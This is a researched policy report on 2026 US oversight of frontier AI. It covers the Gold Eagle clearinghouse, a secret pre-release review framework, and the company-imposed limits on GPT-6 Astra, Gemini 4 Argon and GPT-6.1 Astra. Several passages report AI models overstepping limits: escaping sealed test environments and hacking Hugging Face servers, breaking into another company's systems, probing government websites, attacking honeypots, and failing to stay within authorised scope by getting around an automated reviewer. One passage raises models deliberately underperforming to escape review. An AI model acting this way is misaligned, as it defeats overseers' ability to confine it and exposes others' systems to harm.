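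Officials had already influenced who received Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, and reportedly Mythos Preview, so CNBC overstated the change when it wrote that companies had until then chosen their early customers themselves. The new element in its report was a permanent arrangement to replace these case-by-case interventions.

Other outlets stated the claim more firmly. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, wrote that the partner lists "now require government approval", although CNBC's source was talking about future rollouts. Quartz (2026) wrote more cautiously that the administration was "moving to take control".

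### What Gold Eagle does

Gold Eagle's stated purpose is to get software flaws fixed faster. Executive Order 14409 had required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for this within 30 days. That requirement is in a different section from the one on frontier models. The White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle on 14 July and said it had already begun receiving reports of flaws and ranking them by priority.

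According to Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), the order anticipated three kinds of outside participant: AI developers, or companies using their models, who search software for flaws; software makers, who write the patches; and operators of critical infrastructure, who install them. If a model found a flaw in open-source code that hundreds of banks and power companies use, the clearinghouse would check the report, decide how urgent it was, pass it to the code's maintainers, and then help get the patch to the operators. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that this kind of coordination took months after hackers exploited the Log4j logging library in 2021.

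The government members are the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Defense Department. CyberScoop reports that the Treasury manages the project and that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped build the system for receiving reports, but SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that the administration had not specified who would run the project from day to day. Both can be right if the Treasury oversees the project and another agency does the daily work.

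The White House did not name the outside members. SC Media expected Anthropic to be one, and a senior official told reporters that the project would use closed models, including Mythos, to look for flaws. Mayer Brown noted that the announcement left open which operators would see the findings, how long members would keep them private, and whether software makers would have to fix the flaws.

The announcement does not mention any power over who can use a new model. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, a law firm alert in National Law Review, concludes that Gold Eagle leaves the order's separate process for frontier models unchanged. The alert relies on public documents, so it can't rule out a private plan like the one CNBC's source described. The Treasury works on both Gold Eagle and the frontier model process, and officials who had already decided which banks and utilities to trust with undisclosed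 flaws might well use the same list to choose a model's early customers. But the claim that Gold Eagle itself would control access depends on one anonymous source, and it was about the future.

### Company lists and government lists

Anthropic gives its Project Glasswing partners access to the model, and OpenAI has a similar consortium, Daybreak, for its cybersecurity model. With a model, a bank can search its own private code and ask whatever questions it likes. Gold Eagle, as announced, distributes findings, so a bank that receives only its reports learns about flaws that others have found, mostly in software it shares with them. Gold Eagle is therefore a poor substitute for the two company programmes, whose future CNBC described as in doubt.

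There is a reasonable case for giving officials some say in choosing the early partners. Developers have commercial interests, and CNBC notes that they have often given early access to major business customers. A small water utility brings in little revenue, but an attack on it could do great harm. Officials can also know about threats that developers don't.

The Center for American Progress argues against the arrangement with two hypothetical examples. In one, an administration secretly accepts the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democratic one. In the other, it holds back a company's model while letting through one from a rival in which the president's family has invested. The Center presents no evidence that anything similar has happened, but the examples show why it matters whether the list is public. Anthropic named several of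 Glasswing's first partners, so outsiders could see some of those favoured. OpenAI did not name its June preview customers. If the government helps to choose from an unpublished list under unpublished rules, an excluded company can't tell whether it failed a security test, lacked friends in Washington or was never considered.

### Who wrote the framework and who has read it

The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were responsible for writing the framework. A White House official confirmed that it was final and that officials would discuss it with industry on Tuesday 4 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The day before the meeting, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when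 companies would start using it.

Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, was less sure that the work was over. She called the text the current draft and reported that attendees had suggested another event. The official's confirmation is better evidence, though the administration may still have been open to changes.

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three people familiar with the discussions who said that only companies taking part would receive the details. Schwartz and Palazzolo's *White House to Host AI Companies on Tuesday to Review AI Framework* reported that the administration had invited staff from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Forlini's sources also named Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and various smaller companies. But a source in Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller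 AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials went through the framework. Axios refers to several meetings that day, so some of the smaller companies may have come to the White House without seeing the text.

Nolan also reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Nolan's account is the closest thing to a public list of participants, but it doesn't specify what they agreed to. The companies sent staff, and Nolan does not mention any signed commitment. Some developers were sharing models before the framework existed. According to Forlini, Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

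### Meta comes to the table

Meta, one of the less likely participants, accepted the framework, according to Nolan. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had reportedly helped to stop the May signing, and Meta was not among the five developers that had testing arrangements at the time.

The Center for American Progress wrote that the administration was punishing companies that refused its requests and "pressuring others to join". Meta could be among the companies pressured, but its presence on 4 August is not evidence of that. It is not publicly known what officials would have done if Meta had stayed away.

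Meta also had its own reason to look cooperative. In the same week, it disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a safety test. Nolan, citing The Information, explains that an outside testing firm, Irregular, had mistakenly given the model, Muse Spark 1.1, internet access when setting up the test. OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed similar incidents. Whether or not anyone in Washington had pressured it, Meta would have found it awkward to be the only large developer refusing a government security review.

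### What leaked about the terms

People briefed at the White House told Axios that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. A closed model is one whose developer keeps the underlying files to itself. The sources said the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

The executive order defines a covered frontier model by its cyber capabilities alone. The leaked definition is narrower because it leaves out open models, but it may also be broader, since "national security risk" could include help with making biological weapons. Its state-of-the-art requirement could also exclude dangerous models as the technology advances. A closed model finished in 2027 that was exactly as good at hacking as Mythos Preview was in April 2026 would be about as dangerous, except where defenders had fixed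 the flaws. But it might no longer count as state-of-the-art, and officials would then have no claim to see it.

The framework reportedly states that nothing in it restricts open models once developers have released them. Nolan points out that this excludes the models that worry Washington most, the open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. But these companies were unlikely to give the US government unreleased models under a voluntary scheme, and American testers can examine open-weight models without permission once they are public. Excluding American open models is the greater loss. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so testing before release is more useful for an open model than for a closed one.

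The review lasts up to 30 days, as in the order. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to their public release, according to Axios. This makes the results more useful, because testers can try the safeguards that customers will encounter. It also makes waiting more expensive, since the developer has a finished product it isn't selling. Neither Axios nor Nolan says whether the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, as the order provides, or before release to the public.

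Under one of the leaked terms, Axios reported, "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review, and the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Nolan took this to mean that a developer's own staff would have restricted access to their model. But the term could refer only to the copy that the government is testing, because the order called for rules on insider risk, meaning theft or misuse by people with authorised access.

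If Nolan is right, the rule would make it harder to repeat what happened with GPT-5.6 in July, when OpenAI made changes while officials were still testing. Engineers who can't use a model freely will take longer to fix it. But the rule would address a risk that reviews of public releases miss. Developers use their most capable models internally before anyone else has them, and an unreleased OpenAI model was partly behind the recent break-ins by the company's AI agents.

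Officials from several offices carry out the review, so a developer may still have to satisfy more than one office, as OpenAI reportedly did in June.

The least is known about the choice of partners. Axios could not establish who would qualify or whether foreign governments could. The European Union declined to comment and the UK did not respond. In October it was still unclear whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare. Such a restriction would hurt Americans too, since the UK institute's results on GPT-5.6 were public and CAISI's were not.

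### The campaign to publish it

The White House declined to comment when Axios asked about its plan to keep the framework private. Forlini could not determine whether officials were keeping it private to protect national security, to avoid comments from outside experts or for some other reason.

The executive order partly justifies keeping the framework unpublished, because it makes the benchmarking process classified. There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew the tasks could train a model to do badly on them and so escape review, and a hostile government could learn which abilities the NSA fears most. But these reasons don't apply to most of what a procedure contains, such as where to send a model, when the 30 days begin, who replies to the developer and how officials choose partners. The order neither requires nor prohibits publishing that part, so officials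 could release it and keep the benchmark classified.

Critics who agree on little else objected to the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook meant to protect the public can't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worries about overregulation, told Nolan that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Nobody can tell from the leaked terms whether the framework is too weak to stop a dangerous release or strict enough to work as a licence, because that depends on what officials do when a test goes badly.

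Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information about the framework, according to the Center for American Progress. In early September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right followed with a letter asking the White House to publish it. Stan (2026) reported in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* that Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the group.

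The letter had no immediate effect. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released the framework, and Conner wrote the same on 13 October, ten weeks after the White House meetings. His list of open questions included which models the framework covers and who has access to it. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces are not independent assessments.

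### Whether secrecy favours large companies

The coalition argues that the secrecy entrenches the biggest developers because everyone else has to work without the same information. Part of this is plainly true, since the companies known to have attended are mostly large. How much they gained depends on what they learned that companies that did not attend could not find out from the order or the press.

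| What a developer needs to know before launch | A company briefed on 4 August | A company that was not briefed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether its model is covered | Has heard the criteria, without clear definitions of the main terms | Has press reports of the same criteria |
| How long the review can take | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days, from the published order |
| Which version to submit | One close to release | The same, from press reports |
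| How it must store the model and limit access | Has heard the terms from officials | Has a brief description in the press |
| What result would make officials object | Not publicly known | Not publicly known |
| Who can become a trusted partner | Unclear from the accounts of those briefed | Unclear |

The difference in written information is smaller than the coalition's argument suggests, largely because people who attended told reporters so much. Even the briefed companies reportedly lacked definitions of the terms that determine whether a model is covered. Their main advantage is probably contact with the officials who will interpret those terms, since they can ask how a vague definition will be applied.

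That contact could save a developer several weeks. Suppose two developers each plan to launch a closed model on 1 December. The briefed company asks early, learns that officials consider its model covered, hands it over on 1 November and launches on time after the full 30 days. The other assumes that its model falls short of the state of the art, so it doesn't ask. On 20 November, officials tell it that they disagree and ask for 30 days. If it agrees, its review ends on 20 December and its launch is 19 days late. The executive order lets any developer ask whether its model is covered, so the second company could have avoided the delay, but only if it had known that its model was near the threshold for coverage.

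Most small developers will never be in this position. Axios' sources expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems, and those companies can launch without waiting for anyone. The framework burdens their larger competitors instead. The secrecy is most likely to hurt a developer that is catching up with the leaders and is about to produce its first covered model.

Developers of open models avoid the review, but some told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. The White House insists that it approves nothing, and a published framework could explain to customers what a completed review does and does not mean. While the text is secret, a large developer can let customers infer approval from the fact that officials tested its model. The secrecy may also explain why, according to Nolan, companies working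 with open weights were unsure whether they could submit their models at all.

Secrecy may do the most harm to companies that don't build frontier models. A smaller security firm that wants early access to protect its customers needs to know the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, and the leaked terms don't include them. Without early access, it can't start defending its customers against a new model until attackers can use the model too. Large technology companies are less affected, because several of them were among Glasswing's first partners and already had a route to early access.

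## GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Astra: limits attributed to the companies

Between August and October 2026, OpenAI and Google held back three models for reasons they described as their own. OpenAI slowed work on GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6, and limited what most customers could do with it. Google at first gave its flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, only to vetted cyber defenders. OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. From the outside, these decisions look much like the GPT-5.6 preview, and Argon took the same 13 days to go from restricted to general access. A late or limited launch is therefore weak evidence of government pressure on its own.

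### GPT-6 Astra: a pause and a published threshold

In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one unreleased, had broken out of a sealed test environment and hacked into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks while it improved the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. Astra was not involved in the break-in.

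A separate worry about Astra arose in early August. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities". The term comes from its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to rate dangerous capabilities and decide what safeguards they require. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited both the break-in and the early evidence on Astra. Work on Astra continued under stricter rules. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists isolated test environments and restricted access to networks and tools among them. OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August.

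On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the threshold, which a model meets if it can do either of the following:

- find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, without human help;
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

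Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, the test on which GPT-5.6 Sol had been competitive with Mythos Preview. OpenAI suspected that material in Astra's training data had raised the score, so it built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several operating system flaws to gain full control of a machine from an ordinary user account.

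OpenAI also tested whether Astra would go beyond its assigned task. It took the hardest problems from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in and added "honeypots", tempting targets that a model should leave alone. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the honeypots in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date", meaning the one most likely to stay within its limits.

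OpenAI began the rollout on 3 September with a limited set of organisations. Two days earlier, its post had warned ChatGPT users and developers that extra safety checks might interrupt their work, so it evidently intended to release the model to ordinary customers too. OpenAI restricted the most advanced cyber functions for longer, giving them first to a small group of testers and planning to extend them to other defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Most of the limits therefore applied to what customers could do with Astra, unlike the June limits on who could use GPT-5.6 at all.

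OpenAI wrote that it had "delayed parts of Astra's development and release" to strengthen its protections. It did not say when it would otherwise have released Astra, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the extra work delayed the release. In its June post, OpenAI had not described the GPT-5.6 launch as delayed.

OpenAI does not mention any government agency in its 1 September post, but US officials may well have examined Astra. The administration had invited OpenAI staff to the White House on 4 August to go through the voluntary framework, and Astra seems to be the kind of closed, state-of-the-art model the framework reportedly covers. It is probably a coincidence that the rollout began exactly 30 days after that meeting, the longest review the executive order allows. OpenAI did not conclude that Astra might be Critical until two days after the meeting, and nothing public shows that it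 handed the model over on 4 August.

### Gemini 4 Argon: a stated reason and a government role

Google announced Argon on 30 September. Riley (2026) reported in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* that only members of Google's Fairwind Program could use it outside the company. Fairwind had opened on 3 September with a smaller model and had since signed up more than 650 organisations. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, the programme gives early access to "high-priority defenders" such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services, so that they can prepare before new threats arrive. Members received a version of Argon without its cyber guardrails.

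Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave the reason under his own name. Releasing capabilities at this level safely, he wrote, "requires a phased approach". According to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*, Google wanted stronger protection in four areas before a wider release:

- misuse of the model;
- prompt injection, in which text hidden in a web page or email hijacks an AI agent that reads it;
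- monitoring for misalignment, meaning behaviour that strays from what the user intended;
- the sandboxes that confine the model while it works.

Only the first of these depends mainly on who the customers are. An honest customer's agent can also follow a hidden instruction or do more than it was told to do, so Google had reasons to wait that had little to do with keeping Argon from hostile governments.

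Unlike OpenAI's September post, Google's announcement refers to the US government. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model* quotes the company as saying it was "actively engaged in the U.S. government's voluntary process for pre-release model access". This shows that officials had access to Argon or were arranging it, but the passage does not name an agency, give a start date or mention a request to limit the launch. Google said it would use feedback from early testers to improve the guardrails, and did not credit officials with any change.

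The timing is also unclear. Google described the government process as running "while we gradually expand access". The executive order gives the government up to 30 days with a covered model before other trusted partners receive it, and Fairwind's members had Argon on 30 September. Google may have given officials the model some weeks earlier, or the process may have been looser than the one set out in the order.

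Some coverage made the government's role sound larger than Google's quoted statement did. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet* said Google would release the model only after finishing tests with US agencies and a small pool of partners. Google said it would release Argon "as soon as possible" and did not make the date depend on an official's answer.

The Indian Express wrote that Google was "keen to avoid" a standoff like Anthropic's. The motive is plausible, but the article cites no source for it. It also wrongly treats the Pentagon's supply chain designation as the result of the dispute over Mythos. The designation came before that dispute and concerned military use.

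On 13 October, Google opened Argon to developers, businesses, and Pro and Ultra subscribers, according to Gulf News' *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon AI model for developers, businesses* (2026). A government review that began with the September announcement and took the maximum 30 days would have lasted until 30 October. So either the review began earlier, it took less than 30 days, or Google did not wait for officials to finish.

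Google explained its safety work the same day in a post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). It also published the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026), which has sections on independent external testing for cyber, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. External testing does not necessarily mean government testing; four of the five outside evaluators in the GPT-5.6 system card were private organisations.

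In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) noted that Google could not rule out that the model had reached several of its risk thresholds. He was not reassured by the company's statement that red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds". Google, like OpenAI, therefore had internal launch standards and, by its own account, applied them.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: a failed test

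On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra's public release, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Digital Trends later linked to a story whose headline said OpenAI "cancels" its next model. "Shelves" is safer because it leaves open a release after more training.

Staying within scope means doing only what the user or developer has permitted. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had described one test of this, in which a model does an ordinary office task and an automatic reviewer refuses one of its actions. The model passes if it stops or looks for a safer method. It fails if it tries a similar command or exploits a weakness in the set-up to get around the reviewer. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around the reviewer. OpenAI may have used different tests on GPT-6.1 Astra, but a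 failure to stay within scope would matter more in a model that can break into well-defended systems by itself.

OpenAI is not known to have received any request from US officials before it decided to shelve the model. Shelving it also went further than anything officials are known to have asked of the company, since in June they had wanted only a small preview. The reported reason is specific and reflects badly on OpenAI's product. OpenAI had also just told customers that Astra was much better than its predecessor at respecting limits, so it had little to gain from reports that the next version was unreliable in that respect.

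### How the evidence differs from June

OpenAI said that the government had asked for GPT-5.6's limited preview, but the company also gave safety reasons for a phased release. For the three later models, the companies gave only their own reasons for the limits, and any government role consisted of access.

| Model | Limit | Reason given | Known role of US officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | About 20 customers for 13 days | A government request, alongside greater capability | Asked for the limited preview |
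| GPT-6 Astra | Delayed work, then restricted cyber functions | Critical cyber threshold and the Hugging Face break-in | None mentioned in OpenAI's post of 1 September |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Fairwind members only for 13 days | Risk of misuse and safeguards still in progress | Early access under the voluntary process |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned October release shelved | Failure to stay reliably within authorised scope | No known request |

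OpenAI's published Critical threshold is useful evidence because it predates the decisions about Astra that it is supposed to explain. The company had applied it to GPT-5.6 Sol in June and placed that model below it. Still, OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and judged for itself that the new safeguards were good enough. The threshold explains OpenAI's restrictions on Astra's cyber functions better than it explains why the rollout began on 3 September and not a week earlier.

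A named executive can be held to a statement, unlike the anonymous officials and company sources of June. But Kavukcuoglu's explanation makes Google look careful, so the company would have reason to give it even if it had other motives. Altman took more of a risk in June when he publicly blamed the government for a narrower launch. His statement is therefore stronger evidence that outsiders influenced OpenAI's launch than Kavukcuoglu's is that they did not influence Google's.

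Futurum Group's launch analysis, *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had "independently concluded" that they needed to withhold their most cyber-capable configurations from general release. All three did restrict such models, but "independently" is hard to defend because the companies were watching each other's launches and dealing with the same officials, and staff from all three had been invited to the same White House meeting in August.

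### When a company expects an objection

A company may also restrict a model because it expects officials to object if it doesn't. For example, a developer might believe a model's safeguards need another week of work, but expect an angry call from Washington if it launches within three weeks. It then announces a three-week preview and cites the safeguards, which explain only one of the three weeks. The White House could still truthfully deny having asked for anything.

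Developers had cause to think this way after the forced withdrawal of Fable 5. OpenAI had another reason in September. The Associated Press reported that the company paused training of its latest models hours after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites. Releasing a model a few weeks later that strayed beyond its instructions would have invited an official objection, but it would also have been reckless by OpenAI's own standards.

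Companies were restricting models before they had this reason to worry, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview and OpenAI with GPT-5.5-Cyber. The later limits also don't seem designed mainly to placate officials. Google gave a version of Argon without cyber guardrails to members of a programme with more than 650 organisations, though a shorter list would have been more cautious. OpenAI mostly limited Astra's functions, not who could use the model, which was consistent with its earlier complaint about the government picking customers. This evidence is suggestive at best, because officials could have agreed to both plans in private.

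Each company's own judgement is the most likely main cause of the limits in all three cases. The case is strongest for GPT-6.1 Astra, because the reported test failure would be reason enough to stop a launch under any administration, and it is nearly as strong for GPT-6 Astra. It is less certain for Gemini 4 Argon, because Google was dealing with officials during the restricted period and has not published what they discussed.

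The most useful document would be a dated release plan from before the company first discussed the model with officials, which could be compared with later versions. If Google's August plan already had Argon going to Fairwind members first and to everyone two weeks later, government pressure in September could not explain the sequence. If Google had planned an open launch and changed it after a meeting in Washington, the company's public reason would be incomplete. The recommendation from OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and any record of staff discussing how officials might react would also help.

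Government files could show when an agency received a model, what it found and whether anyone asked for a change. The framework reportedly requires detailed logs of who uses a model under review, so some of these records should exist. But they would be nearly useless for detecting whether a company limited a model without being asked, because it expected the government to want that. Evidence of that would exist only inside the company. Staff are also likely to raise such worries with the company's lawyers, and legal privilege often protects those conversations even from a court.

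## The testing center: reports halted, staff answering to the White House

Government records that might settle these disputes would come largely from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center. In 2026 the center lost two directors in about three months, and officials told it to stop publishing its model assessments. It was also renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). By autumn, some of its staff were reportedly due to answer to the two White House offices that had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6.

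### Two directors in three months

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director in April. The White House removed him four days later, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relays the Washington Post's explanation that the White House had realised he used to work for Anthropic. The company was then in open dispute with the Pentagon.

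A past job with an AI developer evidently did not rule someone out of working at the center. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, came from OpenAI and was still at the center in July. But a director who once worked for a company whose models he will judge has a possible conflict of interest, and the White House may have held the director to a stricter standard.

Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, replaced Burns and resigned in July. Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that a Commerce official claimed everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary. That claim fits poorly with the Commerce Department's April statement, quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*, that Fall would bring the leadership needed to ensure America "leads the world in evaluating frontier AI models". Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took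 over as acting director, and the center still had no permanent director in November.

The center was also short of money. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* gives its 2026 funding as $10 million, unchanged from the previous two years. Transformer puts the total nearer $15 million because it includes half of a two-year loan. Transformer also estimates that the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff.

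### The June instruction

On 9 June, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Wall Street Journal reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out Executive Order 14409. The Journal cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. The article also ran in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston praised Cairncross and said the whole administration was "working closely together", but did not deny the instruction. Neither the White House nor CAISI immediately responded to Gizmodo's questions for *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

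The Journal's sources also said the Commerce Department's May announcement of testing agreements had disappeared because White House officials told CAISI to take it down while they completed the order.

CAISI kept testing models internally and did not stop publishing altogether. On 17 July, NIST released its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, but no comparable report appeared on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6. Officials may have treated GLM-5.2 differently because anyone could download and test it anyway. A report on a Chinese competitor's weaknesses was also politically convenient.

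According to the Journal, the halt was meant to last while the government implemented the order. The agencies reportedly finished the testing framework in August, but in November the Associated Press still described the center as having stopped publishing. Either officials considered the order unfinished, or the halt continued after the original reason for it no longer applied.

The AP also wrote that Congress began asking about the missing reports in August. At least one senator, the Republican Ted Budd, asked earlier, in a 26 June letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Budd welcomed the NSA's part in testing but asked that CAISI work alongside it and publish its research "to the extent possible".

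### Civilian testers and security officials

Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed to give security more weight in model testing, and the Journal called the executive order a win for them. Some officials saw the publication halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over evaluations. Others complained that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. A national security memo the White House published the same week named security officials in its section on AI threats but not CAISI.

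Tech Policy Press describes a broader split in which Bessent, Cairncross and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles treated Mythos as a national security emergency, while David Sacks and his allies treated it as a competitive asset. But Sacks objected to overzealous testing by any agency, so he was not really on CAISI's side.

OpenAI sided with CAISI, calling in early June for the center to have more resources and responsibilities. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told reporters that CAISI could do sophisticated testing and had relationships with the leading companies. CAISI had previously found flaws in OpenAI's own ChatGPT Agent, which the company then fixed.

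OpenAI also had commercial reasons to prefer CAISI, the tester that posed the least threat to its launches. AI analysts told the Journal that developers might worry about national security officials judging a model risky and slowing its release. CAISI offered technical help and could not block a launch. It had also published unflattering reports on Chinese models, which Budd valued because they steered American businesses away from unsafe products. These commercial reasons don't make OpenAI wrong about the center's skill.

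CAISI's findings may have had little influence in any case. Transformer judged the center only "peripherally involved" in the decisions on Anthropic's models and GPT-5.6. Fall's staff seem to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but Transformer saw little sign that the results affected the outcome. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler gave Congress a different impression by citing CAISI when he defended the export controls. A dated CAISI report would show what officials knew on 12 June.

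### Whom the staff answer to

On 12 October, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Kratsios at the Office of Science and Technology Policy and to Cairncross at ONCD, according to a Reuters summary carried by CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

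A senior Commerce official told The Information that Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the center six months earlier, in about April. If so, Lutnick had agreed to share control before the rivalry became public, and Cairncross did not simply take the center from an unwilling department. But the claim suits Commerce, because it makes a loss of control look like the department's own idea.

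Garance Burke of the AP reported on 8 November that, according to two former government officials, the center's officials had recently been asked "to informally report to an office of the White House" (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). The two spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. The longer version of the story, La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, does not name the office.

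The office was very probably ONCD or the Office of Science and Technology Policy, both of which The Information had named four weeks earlier. The AP describes an informal arrangement with one office, while The Information described a planned move under two bosses. The claim they share is fairly solid because The Information got it from a serving White House official. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions. Its statement said Trump had formally established his Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, and had commissioned a report on AI risks.

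Staff who report informally to the White House still officially work for the Commerce Department, but a tester who finds a serious jailbreak might tell Cairncross's office before telling Raman. A congressional committee that asked Commerce about the jailbreak could then miss what the tester told Cairncross's office.

Axios reported that both White House offices asked a company to wait in June. Officials who make such a request would like test results that justify the wait, and once they have told the company to go ahead, they would rather not hear of a new problem. Critics told the AP that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has done so.

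Others told the AP that being closer to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Kratsios gave that view some support when he told a House hearing in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". The move could also give the testers some of the influence that Transformer found they lacked. The AP calls the center an independent division of the Commerce Department, but no statute protected that independence. Congress was still considering a bill to establish the center in law.

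### The request to test before the British

On 24 September, Politico reported that ONCD had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*.

According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". A British official then confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Because both a US and a British official acknowledged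 the request, it is better documented than most of the year's private conversations, though its date and exact wording are unknown.

Some coverage went further than the reported request. Politico had described the Americans testing first, but the summary above *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) said the institute "won't be granted access" to new models.

That order could still leave the British no time to test a model before launch. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March and plans to launch it on 31 March. If US agencies test it alone for 30 days, the British get it on launch day. They would have 20 days with it if the Americans finished in ten.

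Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, which is consistent with the request. The company said the model was available only to a set of US organisations. According to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of Politico's article, Anthropic had said it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad, and it declined to comment on the request. The institute may have lacked access because of ONCD's request or because of a wider limit on foreign access to the model.

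There is no sign that OpenAI withheld anything. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September that his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. OpenAI may still have met the request if US agencies tested Astra first. The company declined to comment to Bloomberg.

British testers therefore went without Mythos 5.1, the only model known to be affected, for at least part of September. Nobody has reported whether or when they later received it.

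The administration then dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October. Reuters relayed the report in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters. The reversal came 17 days after Politico's story.

### What a dated report would show

In its work on GPT-5.6 in July, CAISI may have found a danger and seen the developer fix it, found nothing, or run out of time before finishing its tests. If officials ask a developer to hold a model for two weeks and then withdraw the request, the public sees only a launch two weeks late in each of these cases.

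A dated report would also let outsiders check companies' claims about the tests. For example, Anthropic is the only source for the claim that CAISI praised Fable 5's safeguards.

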